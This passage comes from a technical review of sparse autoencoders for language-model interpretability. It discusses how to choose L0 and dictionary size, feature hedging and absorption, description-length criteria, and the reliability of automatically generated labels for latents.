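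Damage from a low L0 is also harder to undo. Using the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs whose L0 moved gradually to the correct value of 11 and stayed there for the last sixth of training. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct latents, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. They think the latents learned at a low L0 are a local optimum that training can't easily escape.

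If the correct L0 is unknown, it may help to train at two values at once. In the 20-feature model, adding the error at an L0 of 8 to the error at 4 reduced the hedging, and weighting the error at 8 twenty times as heavily recovered every feature. Gao and colleagues' second loss term, at $4k$, is similar.

The 50-feature model also gives some reason to think that a JumpReLU SAE can find the right L0 by itself, since the SAE's L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties. This makes sense if the benefit of activating another latent drops sharply once every feature present has one. In a language model, the drop is probably much more gradual because of weak and rare features.

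### Measuring similarity between decoder directions

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain some of the same frequent feature, their decoder directions should overlap. They measure this with the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|.$$

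If the features are orthogonal and two latents contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature, the cosine between the latents is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. If each contains 0.3, the cosine is 0.09. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. It was still lowest at roughly 11 when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions, so that the features themselves overlapped slightly.

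A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so a few thousand very similar pairs barely affect the average. The measure therefore mostly misses absorption between individual latents and mainly detects features that have leaked into a large part of the dictionary.

### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and a range of L0s on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens per SAE. They compared $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ with results from sparse probing, which trains classifiers for more than 100 labelled concepts, each using only a few latents.

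For Llama, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. For Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher values. Both curves had an elbow near an L0 of 200, just above the point where $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ starts to rise steeply, and probing scores peaked there too. On layer 12 of Gemma, with a billion training tokens per SAE, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

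These values are far higher than those commonly used. Most of the L0s that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected for public SAEs on Neuronpedia were below 100, and Gemma Scope 2 recommends 30 to 60 for most purposes. If the results hold generally, the latents in most public SAEs are contaminated with other features.

The probing peak is weaker evidence for hedging than it looks. The first-letter experiments showed that raising L0 makes latents miss fewer cases but give more false alarms, so a score that combines both kinds of error would probably peak somewhere even without hedging. The peak also coincides with the elbow in $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is more persuasive because $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ doesn't depend on any labels.

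Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the measure is better at ruling out a bad L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding the best one, because some of the curves are so flat. It also agrees less well with probing at high L0. They recommend combining it with other tests where possible, and expect it to be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers often have no labelled concepts to test. Finding the elbow currently requires training many SAEs. A method that adjusts L0 during training to minimize $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real models.

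A single L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how far training activations extend along each decoder direction. Most of these values should be close to zero, because most features are absent from most inputs, but they spread out when latents mix features. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the values were widely spread, and at 200 they were much closer to zero. At 750, most were closer still, but a separate group had appeared at high values. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. BatchTopK can't correct this, because it applies one threshold to the whole dictionary. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high.

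### How the correct L0 depends on dictionary size

Since average L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies, an SAE with one correct latent for each of the $n$ most frequent features must have an L0 of

$$\mathrm{L0}^*(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$. A larger dictionary can hold more features, so its correct L0 is higher. No single value can be right for every dictionary size.

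In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by training SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model. They found that $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 7.6, the combined frequency of the 25 most frequent features, instead of at 11, the total for all 50. (The model's listed base frequencies add up to 6.8 for the top 25 and 9.9 for all 50. Both reported totals are 11% higher, presumably because generating correlated features changes how often they occur.) The latents were also cleanest near 7.6, but they still contained some of the features that had no latent of their own, so choosing the right L0 removes only the hedging caused by a wrong L0.

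For language models, the Zipf frequencies from the discussion of rare concepts roughly suggest that the correct L0 would rise from about 67 for 16,384 latents to 126 for 32 million. The eight GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 3,072 to 98,304 latents but all had an L0 of about 43, so by this reasoning, the larger the dictionary, the further its L0 was below the correct value. This would fit Peng and colleagues' suspicion that too low a $k$ causes much of the splitting in large dictionaries. However, the calculation ignores feature splitting, which holds L0 down.

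In the earlier hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues measured the effect of dictionary size in SAEs trained on real models. They trained an SAE, added 64 new latents, and continued training it alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They compared how much the old directions changed along the new latents' directions with how much they changed along 64 random directions.

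Across dictionary sizes from 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, hedging was by far the worst at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as the dictionary grew but never reached zero. In a separate test, a single added latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

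L0 had much less effect than dictionary size in these tests, and only very low values clearly increased hedging. These results seem to conflict with the later paper's because the two measure different things. Adding latents reveals features that had no latent before, but it wouldn't reveal a feature that already has a latent and leaks into others because its own latent often can't fire. A low L0 could therefore do a lot of damage that this test doesn't detect.

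Hedging also limits Matryoshka SAEs. Their inner dictionaries are very small, so the latents for general features pick up some of their children's directions. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's latent in the encoder, while absorption subtracts it. By giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, they made the two effects nearly cancel in an artificial example with one parent and three equally common children.

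On Gemma-2-2b, giving each inner dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing and reduced splitting compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. However, higher weights did better on a test of removing misleading associations. The cancellation can't be perfect, because children with different frequencies need different weights.

### Tokens that need different numbers of latents

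The true L0 is an average, and individual inputs vary around it. If the five features in the small example were independent, 34% of inputs would contain fewer than two features, 35% exactly two, and 32% more than two. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ would then activate the wrong number of latents on about two-thirds of inputs, even though its average is correct. The proof about mixing applies whenever some input contains more than $k$ features, so a TopK SAE may hedge even at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and they expect their results to carry over to TopK. However, the correct $k$ for TopK may well be higher than the true L0.

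Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, object to a fixed $k$ on similar grounds. They argue that the number of independent ways in which activations vary differs from one region of activation space to another, so the number of active latents should differ too. BatchTopK allows this, but they consider its variation largely incidental, because several strong activations may reflect redundant latents or noise instead of several features. In their design, a small network reads the activation $x$ and predicts how many latents it needs:

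$$\hat{k}(x) = \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(x)) \cdot k_{\max},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the network's output into the range from 0 to 1. A penalty applies when the average of $\hat{k}$ over many inputs exceeds a chosen budget. Choosing exactly $\hat{k}$ latents provides no gradient for training the small network, so during most of training each latent instead gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $\hat{k}$.

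*AdaptiveK* (2025) instead uses a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is and converts the estimate into a value of $k$. The method gives complex texts more latents by design, so its allocation doesn't show that the language model represents more features on those texts. Neither method determines the correct average L0, because the researcher sets the overall level through a budget or a minimum and maximum.

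SAEs that can vary their L0 seem to use fewer latents on easy tokens, though not as few as they could. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports two peaks in the distribution of latents per token. The lower peak comes from the marker at the start of each text, whose activation is especially easy to reconstruct. The SAE used about ten latents for this marker, while an ideal SAE would need only one.

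A plain count can also overstate how many latents matter. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that some designs leave many latents with tiny activations, which count towards L0 but contribute almost nothing. Its alternative, effective sparsity, is the smallest number of latents whose activations make up a given share of a token's total. Stępień and colleagues found a related problem in training, where information could be stored in latents with very small weights, bypassing the SAE's budget. They therefore finish training by selecting exactly $\hat{k}$ latents.

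### A benchmark with known features

SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is a more demanding test of whether a correct L0 exists. Its features overlap and are correlated, and some form hierarchies. Each input contains an average of 34 of the 16,384 features, and the recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents.

They trained five sparse autoencoder designs with L0s from 15 to 45. At higher L0s, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but activated more often when those features were absent, as in real models. They used an L0 of 25 for further experiments, which seemed to work well for most designs.

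The formula for $\mathrm{L0}^*$ predicts a value below 34, because the dictionary can't hold all the features. Given the benchmark's frequency settings, the 4,096 most frequent features should account for roughly two-thirds of all occurrences, which would make the correct L0 about 23. This estimate is rough, because the hierarchy changes the frequencies somewhat, but it is close to 25.

On the benchmark, too, a lower reconstruction error can go with worse latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the lowest error, but their latents were poor at detecting features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best detectors despite poor reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features more correlated, most designs explained more of the variance while their latents became slightly worse at detecting features,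 which is what hedging would produce.

Even when the features are known, the best L0 can depend on the metric. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chanin in which the L0 with the best score for decoder directions differed from the L0 with the best score for when latents fire. An SAE used for steering, which relies on the directions, might therefore need a different L0 from one used for detection.

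### Whether features can be counted

All the artificial data in these experiments uses a fixed list of features, each clearly present or absent on a given input. Its true L0 is well defined because the researchers specified those features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limit their claims to features of this kind. If a language model's features are different, there may be no true L0 for an SAE to match.

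Features that vary continuously are the clearest problem for the idea that the correct L0 is the number of features present. A position on a circle, for example, is one feature but usually takes two active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) describes an SAE that can use more latents for inputs on more complex manifolds. The best L0 for such an SAE would depend on the manifolds' dimensions, and it could exist even if counting features made no sense.

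Strength causes a similar problem. In the 50-feature model, when a feature is present, its strength is nearly always between 0.5 and 1.5, well above zero. If strengths in a language model range continuously down to zero, the number of features present depends on the minimum strength that counts as present. Part of each activation may also not consist of sparse features, as Engels and colleagues suspect. If so, raising L0 would keep reducing the error from that part without revealing more features.

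The tests on Gemma and Llama don't need a list of features. Researchers can compare probing scores and $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ at different L0s whatever the activations are made of, so an L0 of 200 can be better than 50 for a particular SAE even if neither is the true L0.

A model with a very large number of features may also have no correct L0. A reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked what would happen if a language model had nearly infinitely many features of decreasing frequency. One author replied that, hopefully, only a few would be active on any input. That depends on how quickly frequency falls with a feature's rank $i$. If the frequencies fall faster than $1/i$, for instance as $i^{-1.16}$, their sum approaches a limit, which would be the model's true L0. If they fall exactly as $1/i$ (Zipf's law), the sum has no limit, and each dictionary size would have a correct L0 but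 the model itself would not.

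## Whether a few active latents make a simple explanation

Researchers keep L0 low mainly so that people can read the result. Their reasoning amounts to a short argument:

1. People can follow a short list of parts if they understand each part.
2. For every token, an SAE turns the model's activation into such a list.
3. So an SAE makes the model understandable.

Templeton and colleagues describe the small set of latents active on each token, out of the large pool in their SAEs, as "explaining" that token's activation.

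A simple explanation requires a short list of active latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that a dictionary could match every concept with exactly one latent and still be useless to a reader if a thousand of them fired at once. But people must also be able to understand each latent separately. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) calls this independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together should be the sum of their individual explanations. Otherwise, someone reading a list of 300 latents might have to consider 44,850 pairs. An SAE's decoder only adds directions together, so it meets this condition mathematically. Absorption can still break it for a reader, because an inactive "starts with S" latent means little until the reader checks whether the latent for "short" is active.

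A list of active latents also omits part of the activation it describes. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in activations, so they left up to 35% unexplained.

Shortening the list of active latents may not make it easier to understand, either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on a token, in hundreds of SAEs. The most dominant latents were less interpretable than the others and more likely to be near-duplicates. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, lower L0 was associated with higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design. Lowering L0 may therefore remove minor latents from the list and leave the reader more dependent on the ones that are harder to interpret.

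### From one token to the whole model

A list of active latents describes a single token, so a short list doesn't show that the model as a whole is simple to explain. To understand the model on new text, a person needs to know every latent the text might activate, and different tokens activate different latents.

The Zipf frequencies from the discussion of rare concepts give a sense of the numbers. That imaginary dictionary has a million latents and an average L0 of 99. If someone examines $T$ tokens chosen at random from many texts, the expected number of different latents that fire at least once is $\sum_i \big(1-(1-p_i)^T\big)$:

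| Tokens examined | Different latents active |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 100 | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 41,000 |
| 10,000 | 235,000 |

Neighbouring tokens share topics, so a single document would need fewer distinct latents. Still, each token's list of active latents is short, and after 10,000 lists more than three-quarters of the dictionary has not appeared. The raw activations of GPT-2 small are the reverse, with 768 numbers for every token but only 768 coordinates to learn about, although those coordinates are hard to interpret.

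A ten-word English sentence is easy to read, even though English has hundreds of thousands of words, because the reader already knows the words in it. Someone who opens a new SAE knows none of its latents. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability experts judged latents by hand with purpose-built software, taking roughly a minute for each. At that rate, one person would need about 100 working years to judge the 12 million alive latents in the largest Claude dictionary.

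Even a fully interpreted dictionary would describe only what is present at one layer, and a person would still have to work out how later layers use it. I think a narrower version of the argument holds, which is that an SAE can make a single activation readable to someone with a trustworthy dictionary. That may be enough to answer a specific question about a specific text.

### Counting the list in bits

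L0 counts the entries on the list but ignores how many candidates each was chosen from. Information theory measures that choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ active latents from $n$, so naming the active set takes $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ bits if every set is equally likely. For the Claude dictionaries, taking the ceiling of 300 active latents:

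| Dictionary size | Bits to name 300 latents | Counting only alive latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,960 | 3,950 |
| 4 million | 4,560 | 4,370 |
| 34 million | 5,460 | 5,000 |

Each doubling of the dictionary adds about one bit per active latent to the length of a list identifying a token's active latents. Going from 1 million to 34 million latents takes about five doublings, so with L0 fixed at 300, the list grows by about 1,500 bits.

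These figures are too high for a real SAE, because sets are not equally likely and frequent latents are cheap to name. If latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens, reporting whether it fires takes on average

$$H(p_i) = -p_i\log_2 p_i - (1-p_i)\log_2(1-p_i)$$

bits. Adding this up over the Zipf dictionary gives about 900 bits per token, compared with 1,460 if every set of 99 latents were equally likely. The gap between L0 and bits remains. Growing that dictionary from 1 million to 32 million latents raises L0 by 27%, from 99 to 126, but raises the cost in bits by 63%, to about 1,470.

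The extra bits may be useful. A latent that fires once in a million tokens takes about 20 bits to identify, but a reader learns much more from its firing than from the firing of a latent for function words.

In other cases, L0 falls with no benefit to the reader. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with a latent for each value tells the reader one of three colours and one of three shapes, which is $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 = 3.17$ bits. With a latent for each combination, the reader learns one of nine pairs, which is also $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. L0 halves from 2 to 1, but the message is just as long and the reader has nine entries to learn instead of six. (The formula for equally likely sets gives 3.9 bits for six latents and an L0 of 2, because it also counts impossible sets such as red with blue.) In the larger example, with three attributes of ten values each,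 both codes take about 10 bits.

### Choosing an SAE by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose minimizing bits instead of L0. They imagine sending an activation to a friend who already has the decoder. The sender names the active latents and gives each one's strength to $B$ bits of precision, so a token takes at most about

$$\mathrm{L0}\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

bits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, they prefer the one with the shortest message. This is a version of the minimum description length principle, a formal counterpart of Occam's razor.

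They illustrate this with GPT-2, using 7 bits for each latent's strength or raw coordinate. An SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw coordinates takes 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, and they report that it takes 13,993 bits. That last figure appears to be a mistake. Naming one such text takes 1,999 bits, and their formula adds 7 bits for strength, which gives 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by 7 instead. The SAE's message is still the shortest, but by much less than they report. It is also the only one of the three that loses information, since it explains only 93% of the variance.

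They then trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and compared those that had the same error on test images. SAEs with a high L0 and a small dictionary learned fragments of digits, while those with a very low L0 and a large dictionary learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest description, and their latents represented pen strokes that many digits share. Lowering L0 alone would have led to latents that memorize whole digits.

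Description length can also discourage latents for combinations. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two on-or-off features, A and B, and ask whether the SAE should add a third latent for "A and B" and reserve the other two for A alone and B alone. This always lowers L0. Suppose that each feature is present on 10% of tokens:

| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
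|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

At these frequencies, the third latent shortens the message only if the features occur together on more than about 2.5% of tokens. The message lengths differ because each latent is encoded separately. An ideal code for the whole set would take the same number of bits with or without the third latent, as with the colours and shapes. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode latents separately because people have to understand them separately.

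The method does less well against absorption. Suppose that animals come up on 10% of tokens and birds, a kind of animal, on 2%:

| Code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" fires on all animals, "bird" on birds | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Animal" is silent on birds | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| As in the first row, but "bird" is sent only if "animal" fires | 0.12 | 0.541 |

For an ordinary SAE, whose latents have no such order, the message is shorter with absorption. Keeping the general latent intact shortens the message only with a hierarchical code, which Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend developing, and here the reduction is less than 1%.

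The biggest difficulty in using this method to choose L0 is that it doesn't count the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out because the sender transmits the decoder once, while the messages keep accumulating. For the GPT-2 SAE, the decoder takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per weight, as many as the messages for 96,000 tokens. That is a negligible share of the total over a billion tokens, but nearly all of it for a person who wants to understand a few pages.

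If that isn't counted, little limits the dictionary's size. By Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, an SAE with a million latents and an L0 of 128 has the same error as one with 75 million latents and an L0 of 32. At 7 bits per strength, the first SAE's message takes about 3,460 bits and the second's takes about 1,060. With an L0 of 16, matching that error would take roughly 4 billion latents, and the message would shrink to about 620 bits. The two larger dictionary sizes are extrapolations, since the largest dictionary used to fit the formula had 16 million latents. But they suggest that for language models, unlike for MNIST, the shortest message may require a dictionary too large for anyone to train or read.

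The answer also depends on how much error the researcher will accept, and finding it requires training many SAEs to that error. A short message does not guarantee correct latents. An SAE whose L0 is too low can have both a shorter message and a lower error than the correct dictionary, because its latents mix features.

### Letting language models read the dictionary

Perhaps nobody needs to read the whole dictionary, because language models can label the latents automatically. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that shows a model 40 short passages on which a latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and asks for a brief description. A second model then tests the label on other passages. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200, so labelling the alive latents in the largest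 Claude dictionary would cost roughly $2,400. A researcher can use a searchable index of labels, such as Neuronpedia, to look up only the latents that are active on a text of interest.

This is a good answer to the objection about 100 working years of labour. But the quality of the labels now matters a great deal, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Some of the problems get worse as dictionaries grow. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131K latents, about 30% of the latents fired no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% for an SAE with 16K. Part of this was because the passages were shorter than those used to train the SAE. When a latent fires rarely, the labelling model has fewer examples to work from. Labels also tended to be too narrow when they were based only on the strongest activations, and were sometimes too broad to mean much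 when they were based on the full range.

Automatic scoring can also rate a broad label too highly. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which the label "stop" got a high score. They expect such errors to get worse as latents become more specific.

Kim and colleagues collected and audited labels from three language models for each of the 16,384 latents in one SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three experts each judged about 90 to 110 latents by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the rest. By this method, 45 to 51% of the latents were well explained. Most of the others fired on examples with no clear pattern, so a better label couldn't explain them.

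The percentages are rough. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1 against a reference set that one of the researchers made with help from a language model, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. But a rule based on automatic scores alone did worse in one important respect, passing 58% of the patternless latents as well explained. One expert found a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Each label looked accurate by itself, and the expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two.

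Even an accurate label may fail to identify its latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from two models that experts had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 101 of them were called "plural nouns". Picking out one of 722 latents takes 9.5 bits, and a label provided 6.65 on average, which leaves the equivalent of a choice among about seven candidates. Automatic tests don't detect this problem, because a label that fits a hundred latents can predict each of them well. The sample exaggerates the problem somewhat, since many of its latents concern singular and plural, and knowing the model and layer would separate many that share a label. But picking out one latent in a dictionary of a million takes 20 bits, which a label of three or four words may not provide. *Evaluating SAE interpretability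 without explanations* (2025) questions the more basic assumption that a latent is interpretable only if its meaning fits into a few words.

Labels can also fail on text unlike the examples they were based on. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. The latents came from Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20. Karne chose latents whose labels described meaning and which fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Their rate of failing to fire was up to four times as high on a Serbian translation of the sentence as on an English rewording, and up to 1.35 times as high on Cyrillic text as on its letter-for-letter Latin equivalent. The labels gave no indication of either problem. Choosing latents that already worked in English and Russian inflates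 the fourfold figure, but not the difference between the scripts.

To separate faults in the label from faults in the latent, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using labels. They gave a language model passages on which a latent fires, had it write similar ones, and checked whether the latent fired on those too. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, latents fired on 92 to 94% of the new passages at a dictionary size of 65K, but on only 85 to 87% at 1 million. This share, called sensitivity, also fell as dictionary size grew in seven SAE designs with L0 close to 80. Sensitivity was higher in SAEs with a higher L0.

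High interpretability scores didn't rule out poor sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 failed to activate on at least half of the new passages. The passages seem fair, since human judges couldn't distinguish 79% of those that had failed to activate a latent from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. However, Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents that fired too rarely or needed more context, which removed 79% of latents in the largest dictionaries and 51% at a dictionary size of 65K. The results therefore describe the more common latents, and it is unknown how the rest would perform.

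A researcher can therefore rely more on a latent's presence on the list of active latents than on its absence, especially when the dictionary is large and L0 is low.

### Dictionary size and L0 in use

If a short list from a large dictionary makes a good explanation, it should help with practical tasks. Gao and colleagues tested SAEs for GPT-2 small on several measures besides reconstruction:

- **Known concepts.** For each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, they found the single latent that predicted the answer best.
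- **Token patterns.** They looked for a short phrase, possibly with wildcards, that predicts when a latent fires.
- **Narrow effects.** They switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the change spread over the model's predictions.

A larger dictionary generally improved all three measures. Raising L0 worsened the token-pattern measure but improved the other two until L0 reached 512, which is close to the activations' 768 dimensions. At that L0, many latents fire almost constantly.

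It is therefore easier to say when a latent fires with a low L0, but at a higher L0 latents correspond better to known concepts, and removing one has a more limited effect. Which kind of simplicity matters more depends on the use. The token patterns are also a crude form of explanation, and they suit latents for particular phrases better than abstract ones.

Gao and colleagues then tested explanation and performance together. They replaced each latent's activation with the value its token pattern predicted, rebuilt the model's activation from those values, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. This comes closest to testing the argument directly, because the rest of the model runs only on what the explanations capture. Larger dictionaries with a lower L0 did best, though Gao and colleagues claim only that the explanations account for more of GPT-2 than pairs of adjacent words would.

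A larger dictionary doesn't always help. In the SAEs that He and colleagues trained on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, the 65K dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than the 16K ones at the same target L0. They suspect that feature splitting and feature absorption are the cause.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, studied a more practical task, which is making a model forget some facts while keeping others. They taught four small models about fictional authors and trained SAEs with 4K to 64K latents on every layer. To remove one author, they found the 50 to 500 latents that were most active on questions about that author compared with the others, and suppressed them. Selectivity is the resulting increase in loss on the author to be forgotten,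 divided by the increase on the authors to be kept:

| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Hatua and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries help larger models, because they separate what the model should forget from what it should keep.

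The amount of damage also changed a lot, which the ratio doesn't show. On Llama, the intervention raised perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) by 8 on the author to be forgotten and by 3 on the other authors when the dictionary had 4K latents. With 64K latents, the increases were 133 and 24. The larger dictionary was more selective, but it did eight times as much damage on the authors the model should have remembered. On GPT-2 Small, both increases shrank as the dictionary grew. The interventions also weren't equally strong, because suppressing 500 latents switches off 12% of the smallest dictionary but less than 1% of the largest.

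Hatua and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty, so they did not hold L0 constant, and they do not report it. For the GPT-2 models, they reduced the penalty's coefficient in proportion to dictionary size, making it 16 times weaker at 64K than at 4K. For Llama, they kept the coefficient fixed. In all four models, they applied the penalty to the mean activation. If that mean is over all latents, as the notation suggests, the penalty on each active latent also falls 16-fold from 4K to 64K, in addition to any reduction in the coefficient. The larger dictionaries therefore probably had a higher L0, which by itself could have changed which latents were selected and how cleanly they separated the authors. To measure how much of the gain on Llama comes from dictionary size, the experiment would have to be repeated at a matched L0, as Tian and colleagues did for sensitivity.
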